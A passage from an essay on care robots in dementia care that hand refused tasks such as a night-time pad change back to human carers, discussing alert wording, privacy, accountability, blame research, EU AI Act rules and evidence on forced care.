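Who answers also matters more after a refusal than when the robot needs help finding a cup. Almost anyone can point out a cup, but the best person to respond to a refusal knows the woman, has some authority over her care and can get to her bed. Few people meet all three conditions. The daughter knows her mother well but may live an hour away. An operator in a call centre is awake and trained but has never met her. The care worker on shift can reach the bed, and knows the woman too if she has worked there for a while. So in a care home, the robot should usually call the care worker first and use remote people to advise her. SRS tried the family first,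 which makes sense in a private home where relatives have agreed to help, though only some of them will have the legal authority to decide.

Carers seem to want such calls, within limits. For *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 people about what a home robot should do when someone with dementia becomes disoriented and, for example, gets up in the middle of the night. Seven were family or paid carers, and the rest were professionals such as dementia nurses and an occupational therapist.

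Ten participants wanted the robot to bring in a caregiver, mainly when there was a safety risk or the situation was uncertain. Six preferred a prompt, direct notification, and one relative wanted a phone call because it would suggest urgency. But seven stressed that carers' tolerance for the system strongly influences whether they adopt it and keep using it. A mental health practitioner thought it would be much better overall if the robot could get the person back to bed without disturbing the carer.

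That is a reasonable hope for a robot that only talks, but it is more dangerous for a robot with arms, because the easiest way to leave the carer undisturbed is to finish the change without calling anyone. Carers who get too many calls will press for fewer, and a resident who can't describe what happened to her is unlikely to complain that the robot stopped calling. Akinrintoyo and Salomons did not interview anyone with dementia, so their results show what responders will tolerate but not what residents would want. Eight participants also described disorientation as a particular problem at night, when staff numbers are low and families are absent. If refusals are also more common at night, the robot will need help more often when fewer people are available.

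### What to put in the message

A care worker who answers from the corridor knows only what the robot tells her, so the content of the message matters a great deal. It should cover at least:

- what the robot attempted, how far it got, and whether the person is now safe and covered
- what she did and said
- how long the care can wait, and who set that limit
- what the robot has already tried, tonight and on earlier nights

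The message should describe plainly what she did, such as "pushed the arm away twice", which the robot can measure. It should not call her "agitated", which is an interpretation, or "non-compliant", which is a judgement. If she spoke, the message should quote her words or play a recording of them. An experienced carer can learn a lot from her tone of voice, which the robot's software may well misread.

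A person should set the time limit, as in the Andersons' design. For a wet pad, a nurse could set it for each resident during the day, and make it shorter for someone whose skin is already sore. Without a limit, the robot can only report that the pad is wet, and the care worker has to guess whether to change it now or after her round.

Leaving things out can steer the answer even when everything in the message is true. Suppose that the woman has been wet since about 01:30 and that her hip was red last week. She has pushed the robot away twice and said "leave me". It has covered her again and she is quiet. On each of the last five nights she accepted the change. The care worker might receive this message:

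> Room 14. Pad change incomplete. Resident wet since 01:30, recent skin redness. Resident uncooperative. Continue? Yes / No

Or she might receive this one:

> Room 14. Resident pushed robot away and said "leave me". She is now covered and quiet. Let her sleep until morning? Yes / No

A busy care worker will be tempted to tap "yes" to either message. Tapping "yes" to the first sends the robot back to a woman who is pushing it away. Tapping "yes" to the second leaves her lying in urine until morning, with a hip that was red last week. The word "uncooperative" makes her push sound like bad behaviour, and "let her sleep" makes leaving her wet sound kind. Both messages also omit that she doesn't normally refuse, which may be the best reason to come and look.

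A better message would be longer:

> Room 14, 02:40. Unusual refusal: she accepted this change on the last five nights. Pushed the arm away twice, said "leave me". Robot stopped, explained once, waited two minutes, and she pushed again. Old pad still on, she is covered and quiet. Wet since about 01:30, skin red last week. Nurse's limit: 04:00. Come / Robot offers again at 03:15 / Leave until 04:00 / Ask the nurse

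This takes perhaps 20 seconds to read, which is long for a care worker who is holding another resident upright, so the unusual refusal comes first. She can read the rest when she has a hand free, as long as the robot does nothing in the meantime. None of the four replies is preselected, and none lets the robot continue against resistance. A care worker in the corridor can hardly judge whether force is necessary and proportionate, so if she thinks it might be, she needs to come.

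The designers still have to choose which replies to offer the carer and in what order, and those choices will influence her too. Before the robot goes into use, they could test for this by showing care workers the same invented refusal in several wordings and counting how often each wording leads them to choose another attempt. If the answers depend heavily on the wording, whoever wrote the message has made much of the decision.

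### Who gets to know

Whenever the robot calls someone, it also discloses that the woman is wet, needs a pad and didn't want help. The care worker on shift already knows most of this and needs the rest to do her job, but a son abroad or an operator employed by the robot's manufacturer may not have known any of it.

In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems described Annie, an elderly woman who lives at home with a care robot and one day refuses her medicine. They asked which responses were permissible, including ones that infringe her privacy, if missing the medicine would lead to various illnesses. The 223 American respondents broadly agreed that for the most severe illnesses the robot could record the refusal and tell a doctor or a trusted person, but they disagreed about how much it could disclose for milder ones. They also agreed that the robot should never restrain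 her.

A night in a wet pad is usually closer to the poll's milder conditions, so the poll gives little support for telling people outside the care team about every refusal. The poll is also weak evidence because the typical respondent was in their thirties, few worked in health care, and Annie was refusing a pill, which is much less embarrassing to have reported than incontinence.

Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, put similar questions to 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands, with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers. In one scenario, Marie ignores the robot's advice to move so that her leg ulcers can heal, and isn't honest with her nurse about it. Some of the older participants thought the robot should tell the nurse, and one saw no point in having the robot if it didn't. Others called such monitoring unethical or "Big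 Brother-ish". To the researchers' surprise, the older people's groups were the most open to it, although the robot would be reporting on people like them.

Relatives were a harder case. In another scenario, Louis doesn't let his robot tell his family when he falls. After one fall he developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to take turns looking after him. Several participants thought that people who have to deal with the consequences have some right to be told. But participants largely didn't want the daughters-in-law to make medical decisions without consulting professionals, and some thought that his sons, as blood relatives, should have more say even where the daughters-in-law did just as much of the care. Setting a robot to call "the family" can therefore mean favouring some relatives over others when the family may not have agreed who should have a say.

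The robot's settings should separate who is told about refusals from who is asked to decide what to do. A daughter who helps with her mother's care might reasonably be told that night changes have become difficult, so that she can suggest what used to calm her mother. She doesn't need a night-time alert about each refusal unless she has agreed to come. One professional carer in Jenkins and Draper's groups suggested that nurse and patient could look at the robot's print-out together, which would be less invasive than having the robot announce what the patient had failed to do. This is a kinder way to share a record of refusals with someone who can follow the conversation. Jenkins and Draper also suggest letting older people choose beforehand what happens to information about them.

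A log of the robot's calls also records how long the care worker took to answer and what she chose. A professional carer in one Dutch group worried that such a robot could be programmed to turn against her. The log may help uncover neglect, but a care worker who expects her manager to read it may pick whichever reply looks safest on paper.

Video discloses more than a verbal report. A remote operator who takes over halfway through a pad change sees a half-naked woman who may not know that anyone is watching. Ynetnews reports that 1X will blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video, but this gives little privacy to someone whose body is uncovered. The company also uses data from real tasks to improve NEO. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, it tells customers that they can opt out. If a daughter buys the robot for her mother, the daughter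 may be the one who decides, even though the video shows her mother.

A robot that has to call someone outside the room can expose the woman less by covering her first, then sending a description and perhaps the sound of her voice. The camera can stay off unless the responder needs it. If she has refused a pad change, the description and sound will often be enough for the responder to decide whether to wait. If they are not, the responder probably needs to send someone to the bedside.

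## Whether a human decision keeps someone accountable

A common defence of stopping and calling is that it keeps a human accountable. Accountability means that an identifiable person can explain a decision, is answerable for it and had real power over it. The defence has four steps:

1. Overriding a refusal needs someone who can answer for it.
2. A robot cannot answer for anything.
3. A human who receives the robot's call can.
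4. So calling a human preserves accountability.

Handing the decision to a human carer works well when a nurse is at the bedside with ten minutes to spare, but less well when a care worker reads the message while holding another resident upright.

### Why force needs someone to answer for it

Holding down an adult who struggles is normally an assault, so anyone who does it owes an explanation. The woman in the care home may be unable to demand one, but her daughter, an inspector or a court can. They need a person who can tell them why changing her pad couldn't wait, and who faces consequences if the reason was bad.

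The argument about accountability applies only where someone may override the refusal. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, rank autonomy above safety for home robots because an older person is still an adult with her own life to lead. They limit this to people who have the capacity to decide. If such a person refuses a wash, a carer would be wrong to overrule her, even if he could be held accountable for it.

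One objection is that someone could be accountable for the robot's use of force by approving it in advance. Lift doors push people with a preset force, and nobody decides each time whether they should. A care home manager could similarly sign a rule that lets the robot continue despite a refusal once a pad has been wet for three hours. But when she signs, the manager can't know whether a resident will cry out or have a sore hip on a given night. Planning can still settle a lot beforehand, and Dutch care teams must work through a step plan before they give care against resistance. But someone still has to judge whether the plan fits the resident at the time.

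The argument also leaves out neglect. A robot that accepts every refusal and calls nobody never overrides anyone, but it may leave the woman wet until morning, and somebody should be accountable for that too.

### Who may restrain a person in England

Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act protects carers who act in a person's best interests. To rely on it, a carer must first take reasonable steps to establish whether the person has capacity for the particular decision, and must reasonably believe that the person lacks it. The law then treats the carer as if the person had capacity and had consented, but the carer remains liable for negligence.

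Section 6 sets the tests of necessity and proportion for restraint. Proportion depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. Restraint includes using force, threatening to use it, and restricting someone's movement even when they don't resist.

Restraining the woman to change a wet pad at 02:40 is usually hard to justify under these conditions. The restraint must prevent harm to her, so keeping the mattress dry or finishing the round doesn't count. If her skin is healthy, another hour is unlikely to injure her, and force is hardly necessary if she usually accepts a change at five. If she is lying in faeces with an open sore, brief restraint is easier to justify. Even then, the Act requires carers to consider whether something less restrictive would work, such as sending in a colleague she likes.

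The protection doesn't depend on a job title, so a care worker, a nurse and a daughter can all rely on it. But a carer loses it if she knowingly goes against a valid decision by someone with legal authority over the person's care. If the daughter holds a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare that covers the matter, she can refuse a forced pad change on her mother's behalf.

The Act depends on what the carer reasonably believed, and a robot has no beliefs that a court could examine. If the care worker taps "continue" in the corridor, a court might treat the robot as her tool and ask what grounds she had. It might also look at the care home that deployed the robot.

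The law also gives a nervous carer more explicit reassurance about acting than about waiting. Sections 5 and 6 describe when she may act. If she leaves the woman alone, she needs no defence to assault, but she may worry about being accused of neglect, and section 44 makes it a crime to wilfully neglect a person without capacity. A considered decision to wait an hour falls far short of wilful neglect, but a care worker alone at night may not be sure of that.

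### What follows if a robot cannot answer

A robot can report why it acted, for example that the force it used stayed below the limit, but it can't lose its job, pay compensation or owe anyone an apology. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an AI system also can't be a defendant under American tort law, because it is not a legal person.

The care worker may not be the only one accountable, since a company chose the force limit and a care home bought the robot and wrote the rota. Philosophers disagree about how far this helps in finding someone to hold responsible. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, summarises the dispute. Some argue that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness identify someone at fault in nearly every case. Others think that learning systems can be so unpredictable that nobody can fairly be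 blamed.

Neither view gives much support to calling a carer just so that a human is involved. If negligence already covers most cases, the company and the care home are answerable without the call, and it is worth making only if it leads to better care. If unpredictability is the problem, calling a carer solves it only if she can control what happens next.

### Five conditions for the person who answers

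Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't blame me* that philosophers usually consider a person morally responsible only if her actions contributed to the outcome and she understood the situation well enough. In practice, a carer who answers a robot's call meets these conditions only if she has knowledge, time, authority, a real choice, and protection if she decides to leave the person alone.

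| Condition | Night care worker | Daughter on the phone | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the situation | May know the woman well, but sees little until she reaches the room | Knows her mother's habits and history, but can't check her skin | Sees the room now, but has never met her |
| Time to decide | Little, if another resident needs her | Some, once she is properly awake | Enough, unless several robots call at once |
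| Authority | Can give care, and restrain within the law's limits | Can advise, and can decide if she has legal authority | Depends on her role and her agreement with the home |
| A real choice | Only if she can leave the other resident | Can suggest waiting, but can't come quickly | Can withdraw the robot, but may have nobody to send |
| Protection if she leaves the woman alone | Depends on her manager | No employer to punish her, but relatives may | Weak if her employer counts completed tasks |

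The care worker comes closest to meeting all five conditions, but only when she has time. Suppose she is steadying a man in the bathroom when the robot hands her the decision. She can still tap "Come" on her screen, but if she leaves him he may fall. Her other options all leave the woman who refused the robot where she is. The worker can fairly be held accountable for choosing among those options, but somebody else decided not to provide a second worker.

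Faas and colleagues tested how restricting people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. In an online simulation, 274 people watched a delivery drone run into trouble ten times. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose from a list of six actions, of which software had greyed out none, two, four or five. In the last round, every action led to a crash. People with a single option felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Whether people had two, four or six options made no measurable difference.

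So two sensible options may be enough for a short menu on a care worker's phone. But the software in the experiment removed only bad options. Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices", where a designer includes a second option that nobody could reasonably pick. "Continue? Yes / No" is a pseudo-choice if "no" means that the woman stays wet until the day shift and the manager complains. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were.

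The daughter can take responsibility for advising that they wait for a carer her mother likes, because the advice draws on what she knows. Even with a power of attorney, she can't responsibly approve force over the phone, because she can't see whether it is necessary.

The remote operator, by contrast, can see the woman pushing but doesn't know whether this is an ordinary bad night or the first sign of an infection. She can safely make the robot withdraw, but to do more she needs to reach someone who knows the woman.

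So any of the three can be accountable for stopping the robot or waiting a short while, but only someone at the bedside can be accountable for using force, because force takes much more knowledge to justify.

### The moral crumple zone

A responder who lacks time or control can still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

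Her oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level that mattered, and the operators, misled by another reading, shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, and had cut corners in how they ordered valve tests. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error, by which they meant the operators' error.

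In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane crashed within about four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people. The pilots made a fatal mistake, but the controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing, and the stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and came back when a pilot began to reduce it. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

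Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot hasn't malfunctioned. A care robot that stops, covers the woman and sends its message within two seconds could likewise meet its specification. If she has a pressure sore in the morning, the care worker's reply seems to be the only thing that went wrong.

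Elish's most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the woman crossing the road, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

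The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give several patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the cause before the press paid much attention. A care worker who received a message is less protected from blame, because she knew that something was wrong and had a button to press.

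Elish chose these accidents to explain an idea, so they can't show how often it happens. She also writes about public blame, not legal liability. The operators' mistakes were real, so the concept shouldn't excuse people just because they worked with a machine. It is useful because it leads investigators to ask what the designers and managers did as well.

### What experiments on blame have found

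Experiments give some idea of how readily people blame the nearest human. None of the experiments below involved a care robot or a person who refused care, and nearly all asked participants to judge a written story.

NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* describes an experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan in which 164 people read about workplace failures involving a human and a robot. They divided the blame among the human, the robot and the surroundings. Humans got the most overall. A robot described as autonomous got almost as much as the human, while one described as non-autonomous got almost as little as the surroundings. According to the university's press text, participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous, a stronger claim than the one in the paper's abstract. If these results carry over to care robots, a robot that hands over the decision will get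 less blame for what follows, and the person who makes it will get more.

Newer work suggests that working with an AI can make a person seem more responsible for a mistake. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 people, using stories about mistakes in bank lending that didn't reveal who had caused them. Participants held a person who worked with an AI more responsible than a person who worked with another human, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, even when they imagined themselves in the role. They seemed to see the human as the one free to act because the AI was bound by its instructions.

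*In the loop, out of sync*, the study closest to a care setting, presented 780 people with a case in which an AI system wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority and the patient died. In some versions the system needed a nurse's approval, and in others she stepped in only when necessary. People held her about equally responsible in both, and much less responsible when she had no part in the decision. When the system was badly designed for human control, they blamed the IT staff and the hospital board more, but they didn't blame the nurse any less.

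Pointing out the robot's faults may not protect a care home's staff. An investigation might blame the maker as well, without blaming the care worker any less.

Results were more encouraging in Liu and Li's (2026) *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of how 300 adults judged responsibility for a legal decision that turned out badly. On a seven-point scale, they rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 when the AI only organised documents, and at 3.87 when the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. The stories differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show which difference mattered. But participants were given a clear explanation of how little the reviewer could do, which Nyilasy's stories didn't include and the public rarely gets after an accident. People may well make allowance for a lack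 of control if they are told about it.

People may also shift blame from the machine to the user or the victim. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 mock jurors in the United States stories about harm from generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping, and 36% put some of the blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, jurors moved some of that blame to the victim or the user. With a care robot, the user might be the care worker and the victim the person receiving care. It would be especially unfair if a jury decided that this person had caused their own injury by struggling.

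Juries may also judge someone harshly for disagreeing with a machine. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that lay jurors in earlier American experiments were more likely to hold doctors liable who rejected an AI's recommendation. If a robot recommends another attempt and the care worker leaves the woman alone, a jury may hold the recommendation against the worker. That is a good reason for the robot to offer options without recommending one.

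### What a record can and cannot fix

Defenders of calling a human can reasonably reply that a robot makes it possible to record the refusal, the message to the carer and the carer's answer. When a carer forces a pad change at night today, there may be no witness and no more than a line in the care notes. With a fuller record, somebody can review the decision afterwards, and the woman's daughter can ask about it, even if the carer decided badly or in a hurry.

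This is a real advantage, but a log that contains only "02:43, care worker selected: leave until 04:00" would help to build a moral crumple zone. It would identify the person who tapped the screen and nobody else. To support a fair review, the record needs at least:

- **From the robot:** what the woman did and said, the forces it measured, when it stopped, and every refusal it detected but didn't report.
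- **From the responder:** when she saw the message, what else she was doing, what she chose and, if she wants to add it, why.
- **From the maker:** the software version, the force limits, the exact wording of the message, and the replies on offer and their order, with the names of the people who approved them.
- **From the care provider:** how many staff were on duty, how many calls were open, who set the time limit, what training the responder had, and what managers did about earlier complaints.
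- **Afterwards:** whether anyone came, how the woman was, and any injury or skin damage.

The entries from the maker and the provider are the most likely to be missing, because they come from decisions made months earlier in an office. They also matter most if the same thing keeps happening. If care workers answer forty calls in a month and never choose "come", they probably can't come, and a reviewer who looks at one night at a time will miss this.

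Someone independent has to read the record, because the care home and the maker both have an interest in finding that the responder made a mistake. The woman can't correct an entry that misdescribes what she did, and care workers who fear a reprimand may write what they think the reviewer wants to read. A review may prevent later forced changes, but it comes too late to help the woman with this one.

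### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the maker of an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when they are relying on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

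Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene. It doesn't generally require a human to approve each action, and it gives the woman in the bed no role as an overseer. A robot with a good stop button for staff could meet the requirement and still ignore her push.

Whether a care robot counts as high-risk depends on what kind of product it is. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require the AI to be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or to be such a product itself. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The draft counts an AI system that triggers a safe stop in dangerous conditions as having a safety function, so a trained detector that stops the robot when someone struggles could qualify as a safety component. The detector would be a safety component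 if its failure put people in danger, even if the maker described it as a comfort feature.

Most care robots with arms are probably machinery, and the rules for machinery changed after the Commission published that draft. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, most of the AI Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, including requirements for human oversight and automatic logging, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

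If the maker sells the robot for a medical purpose, it may be a medical device. Medical devices stay directly under the AI Act, and the high-risk duties for them also start on 2 August 2028. But RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that simple Class I devices, which makers certify themselves, fall outside the high-risk category. Some lifting and hygiene aids are in that class, so Article 14 might not apply to a robot that does similar work.

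The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to a separate list of sensitive uses. That list includes emotion recognition, so a robot that infers distress from a woman's face could count as high-risk even if its arms don't make it so. A robot that only measures how hard she pushes probably wouldn't count as high-risk on that basis. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Makers can also keep selling a high-risk model without meeting the new duties if they sold the first unit before the relevant date and don't change the design.

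For the care worker, the most important gap may be in Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over into the machinery rules covers the maker's duties but omits Article 26. A robot classed as machinery may therefore need a well-designed way for a human to step in, while the AI Act does not require the care home to ensure that the human has the training, authority or support to use it. National care and employment law may still require this.

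## Whether handing back moves the coercion to care workers

Suppose the care worker reaches the woman's room at 02:50, holds her wrist down and changes the pad. The robot has used no force, and its log shows a pause and a prompt call, but somebody has still overpowered her. A critic could turn this scene into a general objection:

1. The robot keeps the easy contacts and returns the refused ones to a human carer.
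2. Carers under pressure often force refused care.
3. So the design changes who uses force and leaves the amount unchanged.

In a care home without robots, care workers already face these refusals, so handing them back leaves any force where it is today. The design moves force onto carers only by comparison with a robot that would have carried on. The critic's more serious claim is that the total stays the same, and the total depends on two numbers:

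forced care = number of refusals × share of refusals that end in force.

A robot may cause extra refusals, because some people will refuse care from a machine but accept it from a person. It may also lead carers to use force more or less often, depending on how much time they have, who can help them, how well they know the resident and what they fear.

### How carers deal with refusals now

Researchers use the term "involuntary treatment" for care given without a person's consent or against their resistance, including forced washing, restraint and sedating drugs. In *Routinized violence*, Goodman, Funk and colleagues (2025) asked Canadian care-home workers when and why they gave it. They interviewed 29 workers in Manitoba and Nova Scotia (18 nurses, six care aides and five recreation or housekeeping staff). They also interviewed ten key informants at two Manitoba homes and observed each home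 for two weeks.

Many workers said that sending several people into the room was routine. One nurse described a unit where washing a resident took four or five staff, some of them holding the resident's hands to prevent punches. She wished there were time for a gentler approach. Another nurse, who reviewed incident reports from other homes, had read of staff calling in a third and then a fourth person because a resident was fighting. She imagined how frightening this must be for someone with dementia in a small room.

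Residents who didn't fight could also lose out. The same nurse said that staff may push a little harder with an anxious resident who has no history of hitting. In one home, the researchers watched two aides lift a man to his feet without warning and walk him towards his room. He protested, then went along. How hard staff pressed seems to have depended partly on their own risk of injury, which is a poor guide to how much the resident minds. A frail woman is therefore at a disadvantage with both robots and carers, because a robot's force sensor may miss her push and a carer can easily override it.

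The workers feared blame whatever they did. One care aide said that if she left a resident in a soiled pad and a sore developed, the family would complain, but if she changed the resident during a struggle, she would be in trouble for not walking away. A nurse warned her colleagues that they could lose their jobs over bruises, and told them to bring a witness and write everything down. She was willing to let a man sleep in his T-shirt if undressing him risked a broken nose, so resistance sometimes stopped the task.

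A robot's call could upset this balance. Once the log shows that the care worker knew at 02:43 that the woman was wet, any decision to leave her is on record. But the log may not show how hard the care worker gripped her wrist, because the force sensors are in the robot's arm. A worker who fears blame for both neglect and force therefore has a reason to choose force.

Goodman and colleagues recruited interviewees who had experienced violence at work, so the interviews can't show how often refusals end this way. The observers stayed in the homes' public areas between 7:30 a.m. and 7:30 p.m., so they didn't see washing in bedrooms or night care. Few of the accounts gave the residents' side.

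The interviews suggest that force can increase later refusals. A manager at one home, which had since adopted a policy against forced care, believed that staff had unintentionally made one man more aggressive by repeatedly holding him down.

Morris, McCloskey and Bulman (2022), in *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care*, propose the term "iatrogenesis", meaning harm caused by treatment, for the harm that such routines can do. They apply it to habitual, forceful care that staff give to keep a resident safe and dignified. All three have nursing backgrounds, and they accept that staff must sometimes provide care a resident resists. Their paper defines the harm but doesn't measure it, and they point out that researchers still know little about what years of unwanted care do to a person with dementia.

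### Half of people with dementia at home

Moermans, Mengelers and colleagues (2020), in *Involuntary Treatment in Dementia Care at Home*, analysed two surveys covering 844 people with dementia who received home care in the Netherlands and Belgium. About half (51%) had received involuntary treatment, with rates of 45% in the Netherlands and 68% in Belgium.

Involuntary treatment covers more than physical force. Among the people who received it, 83% had "non-consensual care", a broad category that can include forced washing but also hiding medicine in food. In the same group, 41% had psychotropic drugs and 18% had physical restraints, which is about 9% of the whole sample. Some people had more than one kind of treatment.

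Involuntary treatment was more common among people who lived alone, needed more help with daily activities or had poorer cognition. It was also more common where the family carer felt more burdened, which fits the claim that pressure on carers leads to force. But the surveys measured burden and involuntary treatment at a single point in time, so they can't show which came first, and having to wash a resisting parent every day is itself a burden. The difference between two neighbouring countries suggests that local habits, services or rules may matter too.

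The main limitation for the critic's argument is that the surveys counted people rather than refusals. Someone whose carers forced one wash in twenty would count the same as someone whose carers forced all twenty. The 51% figure shows that involuntary treatment is widespread, but not what share of refusals end in force.

A smaller Belgian study comes closer to showing what a hand-back might feel like for the carer. Moermans, Hamers and colleagues (2023), in *District nurses’ experiences with involuntary treatment in dementia care at home*, interviewed 16 nurses about 34 cases, 24 of which involved forced hygiene. In 14 cases, the nurse had shared the decision with the family or the doctor. These nurses were uneasy at first but came to regard the treatment as justified.

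In the other cases, the family had usually decided without the nurse. Nurses often thought the request was wrong and tried to negotiate a compromise, but the family mostly insisted. The nurse then carried out the treatment and found this hard to tolerate. The researchers had selected nurses who had used involuntary treatment, so the study could hardly have found many who refused.

A robot could put a care worker in the same position. If a day nurse has set a limit of 04:00 for the woman's wet pad, the night worker may read it as an order to change the pad by then, whatever the woman does. The worker would then be carrying out a decision she had no part in. It would be safer to define the limit as the time by which somebody must look at the woman and decide what to do.

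### Carers who walk away

The 18 home nurses in Norway interviewed for *Autonomy conquers all* described a very different response to pressure. They said they should not and could not use coercion. They thought forced care did more damage than missed care, partly because a patient who had been forced once might not open the door again. They would go in, sit down and talk, and hope to get to the shower eventually. If that failed, they tried another day or accepted that the patient would get less care.

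Some nurses admitted to exceptions in which they had forcibly washed patients who had soiled themselves, because leaving them seemed wrong. Some had used sedatives before moving a resisting patient from chair to bed. The nurses seldom documented such cases as coercion, so official records would miss much of it. They also rarely assessed whether patients could understand what they were refusing, so leaving care undone out of respect for autonomy may sometimes have been neglect.

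Even with these exceptions, the Norwegian interviews are hard to reconcile with the idea that carers under pressure simply resort to force. These nurses were also short of time. One described a morning list of 15 patients, six of whom had dementia and resisted help. The nurses said such help took about 45 minutes on average, so those six alone would need about four and a half hours. The nurse said she couldn't manage it, and care was usually cut back rather than forced on patients.

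The setting may explain some of the difference. The Canadian workers could call several colleagues into a resident's room, while the Norwegian nurses were guests in homes where the patient could shut them out. A lone care worker at 02:40 has something in common with both. She can't organise a four-person wash, so she may have to leave a strong man wet. But nobody can shut her out of a frail woman's room, and she may be able to overpower that woman by herself. If robots hand back the task, care workers might therefore neglect stronger residents and use force on frailer ones.

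### Whether too few staff is the cause

The evidence that homes with more staff use less force is weaker than one might expect if short staffing were the main reason for forced care.

*Nursing Home Staffing and Quality* reports surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese nursing homes in 2020, 2022 and 2024. After adjusting for how much care residents needed, the researchers found that homes with more direct-care staff per resident had fewer pressure ulcers. They found no statistically significant link between staffing and restraint. The results may differ because preventing ulcers takes many hours of turning residents and keeping them dry, whereas the use of restraint may depend more on what staff regard as normal.

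But the survey may also have missed this kind of force. Goodman and colleagues found that workers who knew about the ban on restraints still held residents' hands during washing and didn't necessarily think of this as restraint, so a home might leave such holds out when it reports its use of restraint.

In *Use of physical restraints on older adults in South Korean nursing homes*, about 80% of 190 respondents said their homes used restraints. Restraint was more common in homes with a poor work environment and, surprisingly, in those with more nursing assistants. The number of registered nurses made no clear difference.

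There is more research on psychiatric wards, though the patients are usually younger and the coercion more often consists of seclusion, straps or injections. *Influence of nursing staff attitudes and characteristics* (Doedens, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 84 publications, excluding studies done only in nursing homes. Four linked fewer staff per patient to more coercion, two linked more staff to more coercion, and ten found no association.

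A later review, *Mechanical restraint in inpatient psychiatric settings*, cites a Japanese study of 7,074 admissions in which wards with more nurses were more likely to restrain patients. A smaller Danish study found no link with staffing. One reason for the Japanese result may be that hospitals there send the patients most likely to be restrained to the wards with the most nurses, as *Strengths Model-Based Nursing Interventions for Inpatients in Psychiatric Inpatient Settings* explains. A simple comparison between wards could then hide any benefit from the extra nurses.

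Extra staff may also make some kinds of force easier. Four people can hold a resident down for a wash, which one person usually can't do alone. If a home responds to resistance by sending in more people, hiring more staff won't by itself reduce the use of force.

Understaffed homes may use drugs in place of care from staff. The Pension Research Council's *The Hidden Cost of Staffing Shortages in Nursing Homes* links nurse shortages in American homes to greater use of antipsychotics, which 20% of residents receive on average. Some of those residents have an illness that these drugs treat, so the figure doesn't measure sedation. Sedation would be easy to overlook in a home with care robots. A drowsy resident doesn't push the robot away, so the robot doesn't call a carer, and the manager sees fewer refusals and assumes that care has improved. A home that counts refusals should therefore also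 track how many sedating drugs its residents get.

Short staffing remains a plausible cause of some forced care, and the workers blame lack of time. But the studies give no reason to expect extra staff to reduce force unless those staff have the time and instructions to try another approach.

### Who keeps the time the robot frees

A robot that did the easy contacts would free a great deal of carers' time. Suppose two carers work the invented night of 200 contacts and 20 refusals without a robot, on an eight-hour shift. At five minutes each, the contacts take 1,000 minutes, and the carers have 960 between them, so they are already slightly behind. If one of them spends 45 minutes persuading a reluctant resident, eight other residents miss their turn.

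Now suppose that a robot does the 180 contacts that residents accept and hands back the other 20. The time for each refusal depends on the rota:

| Rota | Refusals for each carer | Time for each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Both carers stay | 10 | 48 minutes |
| The home cuts one carer | 20 | 24 minutes |
| One carer covers refusals from almost five such units | 96 | 5 minutes |

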